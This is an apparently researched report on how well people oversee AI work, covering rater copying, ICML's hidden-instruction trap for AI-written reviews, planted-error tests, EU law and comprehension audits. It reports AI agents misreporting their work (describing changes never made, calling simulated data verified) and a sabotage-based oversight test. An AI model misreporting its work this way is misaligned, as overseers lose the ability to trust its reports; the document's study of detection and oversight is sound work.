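A second check is most useful when it misses different faults from the first. Suppose an AI and a human each miss 20% of the faults. If their errors are independent, 4% of the faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

Now suppose the human copies the AI's verdict on 70% of items and judges the other 30% independently. On the copied items, both miss the same 20% of faults. The share that gets past both is

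$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.04 = 0.152.$$

That is 152 faults in every 1,000, nearly four times as many. The human still misses 20% of faults, whether or not they copy the AI. Someone who checked only the human's score would therefore see no problem, and might even be reassured by how often the human and the AI agreed.

Two judges will make some of the same errors even when neither copies the other, because some items are hard for everyone. In Shi's study, the errors of unassisted people and an AI had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. At these correlations, if each judge misses 20% of faults, 10.6% of faults would get past both a human and an AI, and 13.6% would get past two AIs. A person can therefore add more than a second AI of similar accuracy, provided the person judges independently.

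Merely showing people an AI's suggestion makes their judgment less independent. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts where the right label was partly a matter of opinion. Those who saw AI suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the AI's. A developer who evaluates a model against such labels is partly comparing it with its own suggestions. In the experiment, the AI scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people who worked without it.

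Shi and colleagues suggest having people record a judgement before they see the AI's advice. The developer can then compare this independent answer with the final one, though on very difficult work the first answer may be little better than a guess. The method also fails if the person secretly gets the first judgement from an AI.

### Raters and reviewers who use AI

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they had used it for evaluation tasks, and that internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, Grammarly and even AI detectors. The dismissals don't show how common this is.

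*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid online workers to write free-text answers, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. Most judged by writing style or unusually fast completion, so they may have accused some honest workers and missed careful cheats. The paper cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of such workers used AI to produce text, and that 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

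A rater who only picks an option leaves even less evidence of AI use. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out that many AI-detection methods need text to analyse, so they do not suit multiple-choice labels. Jain's and Shi's oversight studies used raters from Prolific, and if some of the supposedly unassisted raters consulted an AI, those studies may underestimate how much human judgement differs from an AI's.

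The strongest evidence comes from academic peer review, where researchers assess each other's papers before publication. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on AI use for its 2026 reviewers. Policy A banned AI, while Policy B let reviewers use it to help understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

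ICML's organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, invisible to a human reader, that told an AI to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. A person also checked every suspicious review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001, so this is much stronger evidence than an ordinary AI detector's score.

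The 795 reviews were about 1% of all the conference's reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among people who had agreed to the ban must have been higher. The true number of violations was probably above 795, because the trick was public knowledge for almost the entire review period and mainly caught people who gave the whole paper to an AI and pasted in the result. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the reviews, but even an accurate review can fail to provide the independent opinion that the conference wanted.

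ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, let its 2026 reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what it wrote. This rule is easier for honest reviewers to follow, but it does not make their reviews independent, because several reviewers of a paper may openly consult the same model and give the editor the same opinion.

### Whether overseeing erodes the skill it needs

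An overseer who starts out competent and independent may not stay that way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

Some researchers argue that AI agents make human oversight even harder, because the overseer has to follow a long stream of plans and actions that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Requests for approval become routine, and people stop looking closely at what they approve. As they do less of the underlying work, they also lose the knowledge needed to spot a problem. If the developer then trains the agent on their approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. That would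 weaken oversight further, and the next round of training would use even worse approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. To the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they reply that these would help, but that a tired overseer may not read an explanation and a wrong one can mislead. Another objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on the approval of inattentive people could make the AI worse.

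The warning is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that overseeing itself erodes skill. Some of the support comes from developers' accounts of boredom and fatigue, and studies of lasting skill loss are few and inconsistent, as the two colonoscopy studies show. Jain's unassisted raters became more accurate between rounds. Weaker raters may have dropped out, but the most likely reason is that the raters got practice by checking facts themselves. People who approve an agent's requests without examining them don't get that practice.

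Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would therefore help even if the problem is smaller than they claim. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks, and switch between AI-assisted and unassisted work. They also recommend that employers stop rewarding people for approving as much as possible. They mention planting known errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention, but warn that this is also workplace surveillance.

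### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires some overseers to be competent. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants, must design them so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

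The two articles fit the view in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) that overseers need both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. An overseer with responsibility but no real power to prevent harm gives only an illusion of human control. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

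These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The duties do not cover contractors who rate a model's answers during its development, although those ratings can affect every later use of the model. Neither article sets a test or pass mark for competence. An organisation might try to satisfy Article 26 with a training certificate, but a certificate would not show whether the overseer could catch an error that the AI had missed.

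## Testing overseers with planted errors

An employer can test whether an overseer catches errors by planting known errors in the work the overseer reviews. Oertel's experiment used planted faults to test how well programmers understood code, and airports have long used them to test baggage screeners.

### How a test works

Suppose a company wants to test the people who approve programs that an AI has written.

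1. The organisers collect ordinary programs that experts have checked carefully. If one of these still contains a real fault, a reviewer who finds it will wrongly seem to have raised a false alarm.
2. They put a known fault into some programs and leave others unchanged. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which tested AI reviewers, used 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean one. A reviewer who objects to anything complicated will reject both versions equally often. With human reviewers, different people should see the two versions.
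3. They mix these programs into the normal workload. Reviewers know that tests take place, but not which programs are tests.
4. The reviewer approves or rejects each program and points to the fault. Rejecting a faulty program for the wrong reason should not count as finding it.
5. The organisers count the results, tell the reviewer how they did, and remove every planted fault before anyone can run the program.

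### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate, $H$, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Both matter, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, combines them into a measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

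The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.8) \approx 0.84$ and $z(0.1) \approx -1.28$. Someone who flags faulty and sound items equally often has a $d'$ of 0. The table compares two invented reviewers who each check 1,000 programs, 20 of them faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
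| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Faults found | 16 | 18 |
| Sound programs flagged | 98 | 294 |

Reviewer B finds more faults because B flags more programs of both kinds, but B is worse at telling faulty programs from sound ones. The company might still prefer B if a missed fault could delete thousands of accounts and a false alarm wastes ten minutes. Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty programs from sound ones, but the right level of caution depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

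A perfect score can't be used directly, because $z(1)$ is infinite. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a common correction that adds half to the count and one to the total, so 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 98%. They also recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks, since a single task usually contains few errors.

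Small tests give very imprecise results. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 faults, the 95% interval for their true hit rate, calculated with the standard Wilson method, runs from about 58% to 92%. Finding 80 of 100 narrows it to between 71% and 87%. Two false alarms on 20 sound items give an interval of 3% to 30% for the false alarm rate. A test with 20 faulty and 20 sound programs could therefore easily fail to distinguish reviewer A from reviewer B.

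### Threat images at airports

Airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for testing screeners with planted images. In the version in UK law as of August 2023, the system must show planted images without warning and give screeners feedback on their hits, misses and false alarms. Employers must evaluate each screener every six months. Screeners who operate X-ray equipment must also requalify at least every three years, through a standard image test and a review of their performance at work.

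*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The images appeared on 2.9% of bags. The paper calculates how many planted images each screener had to see before the scores reliably separated stronger screeners from weaker ones.

| Reliability of the scores | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year |
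|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (enough for a first indication) | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 (the minimum for decisions about individuals) | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers of images needed rose because average hit rates approached or passed 90%, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure. Screeners may have become better at the job or more familiar with the images, and the data don't show which. In the last half-year, no screener saw enough images to reach a reliability of 0.9.

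Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of them. When a screener's hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher. An earlier, much smaller study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this one is useful evidence that planted images measure a real skill. However, screeners caught a higher share of planted images than of covert items, so a screener who finds 90% of planted images will probably miss more than 10% of real threats.

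The study could not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. A screener who flagged almost everything would therefore have scored well. An AI developer could avoid this problem by including items it knows are free of errors.

### Control questions for raters

Companies that pay people to label data can use control questions, which are ordinary-looking items with known answers. A company might mix ten control questions into a batch of two hundred items and reject the batch if the worker gets more than two of them wrong. If each question has two possible answers, someone who guesses will pass about 5% of the time.

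Control questions are much less effective at catching a worker who copies an AI's answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the worker passes the same check 93% of the time. The company then has good evidence that the labels are fairly accurate, but almost none that a person judged anything. Control questions also don't help with matters of opinion, because they need answers that experts agree on.

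### Simulator examinations for nuclear operators and pilots

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate US nuclear reactors. Licensed operators must pass an operating test at least once every calendar year and a written examination in each two-year training programme, according to the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Operating tests*, the operating test consists of a plant walkthrough and, usually, a simulator session.

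In the simulator, examiners make equipment fail and watch what the crew does. Under one NRC checklist, a scenario should include two to four abnormal events, one or two major disturbances, and at least two critical tasks that the examiners chose beforehand. Crews have to respond to a fault as well as notice it. At the Millstone 3 plant in 1990, NRC examiners saw a shift supervisor become so involved in minor alarms that he lost track of the plant's overall state.

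An operator who fails may have to leave shift duty, retrain and retake the test. The plant's owner normally runs these examinations while the NRC inspects them. If half or more of the operators fail, the NRC may investigate the plant's training, and it can run the examination itself if it has lost confidence in the owner. An AI company that tests its own overseers has a similar conflict of interest, since a poor result could delay a release.

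The NRC examined 4,290 operators in this way in fiscal years 1989 to 1994, and the average pass rate was about 90% (NRC, 1996). A separate analysis for the NRC found that crews had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks. That analysis did not investigate whether people would do as well in a real accident, and it includes a warning not to infer that they would. Operators also know that they are taking a test, so these results show how they handle faults they expect, rather than whether they would notice an unexpected one during a quiet night shift.

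Airline pilots take similar checks in a simulator, where an examiner might shut down an engine. Under EU rules, pilots usually take these checks every six months. An AI company may need to test its overseers more often, because a new model can make different mistakes from those of the model they learned to supervise.

### Finding errors in an AI agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people notice errors that an agent has actually made. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

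In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's finished work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants caught 39% of wrong answers and accepted 92% of correct ones. With a short explanation linked to evidence, they caught 52% and accepted 83%. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they caught 65% and accepted 100%. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's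 process had looked reasonable.

The third study tested an improved version of the requirements list against the ordinary record. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, spending about five minutes on each. Accuracy was 77% with the improved list and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the improved list. Those two judgements would raise $d'$ from about 1.4 to 2.2 after the usual correction, even though the number of errors caught stayed the same. A small study that reports only accuracy or only $d'$ can therefore be misleading.

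Participants who correctly identified an error were faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed an error were more confident with it, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that rows of green check marks may have reassured people, since the list marked a requirement as complete if the agent reported it complete.

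These studies are too small to give a precise hit rate. Still, it is discouraging that participants missed almost half of the wrong answers in favourable conditions. They knew they were looking for errors, and half the answers in the last study were wrong.

### Rare faults and unread work

Some faults are much rarer in ordinary work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 program changes proposed by AI agents, each with a written description. In 1.7% of them, the description badly mismatched the code, most often because it described a change the agent had not made.

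Visual-search research cited by Buser and colleagues found that people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, partly because they become readier to say that nothing is there. This lowers both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, points out that these rates do not depend mathematically on the share of faulty items. Human reviewers' rates can still change with that share, because it affects how people behave. A test in which half the items are faulty will therefore probably overestimate the share of faults a person catches in work where faults are rare.

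A realistic test takes a long time. If 3% of programs contain a planted fault, a reviewer has to check more than 3,300 programs to encounter 100 faults. At 20 programs per working day, this would take about eight months. A company could get a result for a whole team sooner by combining its members' scores, but it would learn less about each person. Planting faults more often would shorten the test and may also keep reviewers alert, which is one reason airports do it.

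Faults can also get through because nobody looks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular software projects. AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments that did exist. People may have read some changes without commenting, and planted faults could help show how often this happens. A miss in such a test would be evidence about the review process, and it would be unfair to count it against a particular reviewer.

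### Reviewers who recognise the tests

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers found that 34% of such images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. The researchers did not test whether screeners used these clues, but a screener who learned to look for them could score well without getting better at finding real threats.

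Planted faults in programs can have similar flaws. A planted line may differ in style from the rest, or the fault may be one that this AI never makes. Repeating the same faults also lets colleagues warn each other. EU rules limit such repetition in airport screening. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for regular additions to the image library and kept the detailed performance requirements secret. Under the current regulation, a system that shows complete pictures of bags, instead of adding threats to pictures of real bags, should reasonably ensure that a screener does not see the same picture again within 12 months.

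Feedback on their results helps reviewers learn, but it can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it planted nothing there. Similarly, a program with no planted fault can still contain a real one.

### Faults that a capable AI would make

Oertel's planted faults were small local changes, such as a reversed condition. An agent's own errors can be harder to see because they involve many steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68 of the runs analysed (72%) contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the problem became visible, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In one case, an AI checking information about gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A reviewer who read only the final report could easily miss this, so a realistic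 test should include faults that can be found only by comparing different parts of the record.

Organisers can also plant faults that people's usual shortcuts would miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A useful planted fault would therefore be code that passes its tests but departs from the plan.

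Deliberate sabotage is harder to imitate, because a capable AI could choose faults that its particular reviewers tend to miss. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test a company's oversight by directing an AI to undermine research. They note that the proposal mainly concerns automated oversight rather than people's understanding. The faults that AI introduces could also be used to test human reviewers, but good results would apply only to sabotage about as subtle as those faults.

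### Reviewers who ask an AI

A reviewer can also pass by giving the program to an AI and repeating its answer. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of how well people work with AI, call the success rate of the best such low-effort strategy the "AI floor". If $c$ is this rate and $u$ is the share of faults that the person could find alone, and the person copies the AI whenever they find nothing, their hit rate is

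$$H = c + (1-c)\,u.$$

Suppose the AI finds 80% of the planted faults. A reviewer who could find half of them alone scores 90% with its help, and one who could find only a fifth scores 84%. The AI reduces the difference between them from 30 points to 6. A test with this 80% floor needs about nine times as many items to measure people as precisely as a test without it, by another of Peh's formulas.

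Organisers can reduce the problem by giving each item to the AI first and keeping only the faults it misses. If the AI misses a fault in all 29 attempts, they can be 95% confident that it would find that fault less than 10% of the time. They have to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Peh and colleagues report that many familiar ways of making a task hard did not work against current models, but that only one of 155 simple copiers reached the passing standard in their grading tests. It therefore seems possible to find suitable items, although this will become harder as models improve.

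### Testing with and without AI

An employer should test reviewers both in a supervised session without AI and with their usual AI tools, because a good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other.

| Without AI | With AI | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The reviewer can find faults alone and still does so when AI help is available |
| Good | Poor | The reviewer trusts the AI too much, or its output distracts them |
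| Poor | Good | The AI supplies most of the ability, so the reviewer is a weak check on it |
| Poor | Poor | The reviewer needs training, or the work needs someone else |

A reviewer who does well only with AI may still be useful, since some kinds of help, such as the search results and quotations in Jain's study, do not make people worse when the AI is wrong. To check whether this holds for a reviewer, the employer needs to measure their hit rate with AI separately for faults that the AI points out and faults that it misses. The test should also include sound programs in which the AI wrongly flags a fault, because otherwise a reviewer who accepts every warning would look careful.

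The comparison is fair only if the AI is the main difference. A reviewer who does well in a supervised test without AI and badly in covert tests at work may have trusted the AI too much, or may pay less attention during ordinary work. Running both tests under supervision, with different faults in each and half the reviewers starting without AI, would help separate these explanations. It would still not show how much a reviewer understands of the programs they correctly approved, which an examiner can explore by questioning the reviewer.

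## Comprehension audits in AI development

An examiner who questions a reviewer about approved work has to decide how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that below a minimum level of understanding, a person only appears to oversee an AI. A comprehension audit could check whether people in AI companies meet such a minimum by having independent experts question those responsible for a piece of AI development on their understanding of it.

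### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin and colleagues call their minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They define it as the least understanding of a task that someone working with AI must keep in order to oversee the work meaningfully, exercise their own judgement and answer for the result. It has three dimensions:

- Verification capacity is a person's ability to check an AI's output instead of accepting it because it looks plausible.
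- Comprehension-preserving interaction means designing AI tools so that people keep reasoning, for example by asking for the user's assumptions before giving an answer.
- Institutional scaffolds are the rules, working time and incentives that allow people to check properly.

Only verification capacity describes the person, and the other two are conditions that help people stay above the threshold. Elsewhere the paper divides a person's understanding into verification, reconstruction and boundary awareness. In the earlier example of a program that deletes inactive accounts, an overseer verifies the program by looking for customers it would treat wrongly. Reconstruction means working out why it deleted a new customer's account. Boundary awareness means realising that nobody has decided how to treat a missing login date, and stopping the program until somebody does. Lin and colleagues argue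 that strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another.

An overseer needs to understand the work but need not be able to do all of it alone. A developer, for example, needs to know what a program assumes, how it can fail and why it was designed that way. Lin and colleagues want organisations to test this understanding periodically, with no AI help allowed, for instance by asking developers to diagnose a planted bug. They set no pass mark, because the understanding needed depends on the role. If overseers cannot reach the minimum, Lin and colleagues say the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the overseer's role or give the responsibility to someone who can fulfil it.

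### Whether oversight fails abruptly

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at the threshold instead of declining gradually. They reason that AI help covers the gaps in people's understanding under normal conditions, but when something unusual happens, the overseer needs the missing understanding to work out which assumption failed.

This plausibly explains why a loss could go unnoticed, but there is very little evidence for an abrupt threshold. The paper cites earlier work on automation and safety to support the claim and contains no data of its own. The programming experiments described earlier did not look for a threshold, and their results look more like a gradual decline. In Oertel's experiment, for example, people found the most faults in their own code, fewer in code they had written with AI and the fewest in code they had never seen. To find a threshold, researchers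 would have to test people with many levels of understanding and see whether their ability to handle problems drops sharply below a certain level.

A moderate loss of understanding could also weaken oversight severely, even without a threshold at which oversight suddenly fails. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who approves an agent's actions has to keep track of its goals, its plan, its current state and what it has already done. Suppose an overseer can stop an incident only by getting five separate things right. With a 95% chance of getting each one right, the overseer stops 77% of incidents. At 80%, the overseer stops 33%, and at 60%, only 8%.

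The case for checking people's understanding is the same under both accounts, but how to set the pass mark depends on which one is right. If there is a real threshold, an organisation can try to find it, whereas if the decline is gradual, it has to decide how much risk to accept.

### How a comprehension audit would work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. This means Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The person can do this without understanding the work in depth.

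An audit covers one "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change in how the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results answer for all of it, no matter how much an AI did.

1. **Selection.** Auditors choose contributions because they are important or new, because there are signs that nobody reviewed them closely, or at random. They have a limited budget of audits, and at least some of the choices should be random.
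2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They may decide that an audit is unnecessary and write a short report explaining why, unless they selected the contribution at random, in which case they have to go ahead.
3. **Short notice.** The company then learns of the audit and proposes who will attend. The auditors check these names against the history of the work and can require others to come. The meeting takes place too soon for the team to fill serious gaps in its knowledge, although the proposal does not specify a number of days. If the meeting does not happen in time, the contribution goes on hold.
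4. **Questioning.** In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why it has this design and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to mention anything they learned only after finishing the work.
5. **Grading.** The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and comes with a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
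6. **Pause.** After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company stops releasing anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its permission to release, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.
7. **Appeal.** The team can correct a draft of the report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new one would give the team more time to prepare. The pause normally continues during the appeal.

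Bodkin and colleagues require different depths of understanding for different aspects of the work, to answer the possible objection that nobody fully understands why large AI models behave as they do.

| Tier | What the team must understand to this depth |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
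| Limited | The inner workings of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour, where the team need know no more than the field does |

### An audit compared with a thesis defence

Bodkin and colleagues compare the meeting to a thesis defence, the oral examination in which a doctoral candidate answers questions about their research.

| | Thesis defence | Comprehension audit |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' preparation | They read the thesis | They study the code, results and records |
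| Questions | Live, with follow-ups | Live, with follow-ups |
| Results | Pass, pass with corrections, or fail | Pass, conditional pass, or failure |
| Who has to know the answers | The candidate | At least one member of the team for each important aspect |
| Notice | Usually weeks or more | Too short to learn the work |
| Understanding that counts | On the day | When the team approved the work |
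| Effect of failing | The candidate does not get the degree | The company pauses work and releases |

Comprehension audits and thesis defences use very similar methods of questioning and grading, but they assess understanding at different times. A doctoral candidate who spends a month studying their own thesis before the defence has done what the examiners hoped. If an AI team did the same before an audit, it might conceal that nobody understood the work when the company began using it.

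Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the questioning with an invented case, which an AI drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that tries many ways of adjusting a model and automatically passes the best version to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a trial that stops early, and the leader replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where the program does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed trials. An unfinished trial could therefore win partly on scores for tests that were never run, and nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team passes on design but fails the audit, even though the program had passed all its automatic tests and colleagues had reviewed every change.

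In another invented case, an engineer repeats a test after getting an odd result and reports only the second result. The engineer can list three possible causes of the odd result but, when pressed, cannot justify leaving it out. The team still passes, because Bodkin and colleagues regard this as poor scientific judgement rather than a failure to understand the work. They have good reason to separate the two, since people will hide their mistakes if every mistake means failing the audit. But the line is hard to draw here, because the engineer wrongly thought that repeating the test on another machine limited the possible damage. Another auditor could reasonably conclude that the engineer did not understand what the repeat could show.

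### How many audits a company needs

The audits are mainly meant to reveal a general loss of understanding, so one question is how many it takes to find at least one failure. Suppose that a share $f$ of all contributions would fail and that auditors choose $n$ of them at random. Each audit misses the problem with probability $1-f$. If the failures are independent, all $n$ audits miss it with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the probability of finding at least one failure is

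$$p = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)},$$

which auditors round up to a whole number. For a failure rate of 25% and a 99% chance of finding a failure, $n = \ln 0.01 / \ln 0.75 \approx 16.01$, so they need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
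|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The table assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, a true failure rate of 25% appears as 15%, and the number of audits needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure rises from 17 to 29. Auditors who know where to look can do better than random selection, but their results then won't be representative of the whole company.

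Seventeen audits without a failure would be less reassuring than the 99% figure may suggest. They would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 16%, or below 27% if auditors recognise only 60% of failures. Failures may also cluster in a few teams with the same careless habits, and auditors could easily miss them all by sampling other teams. Spreading the audits across teams reduces this risk.

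More auditing also produces more wrongly failed audits. If auditors wrongly fail 5% of the teams that understand their work, 17 audits would produce at least one failure 58% of the time, even in a company where every team understands its work. If 10% of teams deserve to fail and auditors recognise 60% of these, 100 audits at the same error rate would produce, on average, 6 correct failures and between 4 and 5 wrong ones. Since each failure halts releases, a company would have good reason to ask for a second opinion, and the appeal process matters as much as the number of audits.

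### What code-review records show

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining human attention in public software projects. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter, about 17% of proposed changes contained traces of AI use. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

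People other than the author consistently reviewed roughly 80% of changes without detected AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, often by automation, the share that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, although the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

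The number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell much further. By June 2026, it was 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI-assisted | June 2026, no detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Average size of a reviewed change | 366 lines | 772 lines | 603 lines |
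| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals.) Much of the fall happened because changes became larger. Reviewers wrote only about a quarter fewer comments per change than before, and about as many on AI-assisted changes as on others. Twice as much code with fewer comments suggests that people look less closely at each line, but the line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers may sensibly skip.

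### Why activity is a weak proxy for understanding

Even an accurate measure of attention would not show whether reviewers understood what they read. A reviewer can study a change carefully and approve it without comment, or leave ten comments about variable names. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. Many of the others shared knowledge or suggested better approaches, so fewer comments may mean that colleagues teach each other less, even if they find as many defects.

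Many AI-generated changes receive no recorded review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were careful or confused, or that the code was worse.

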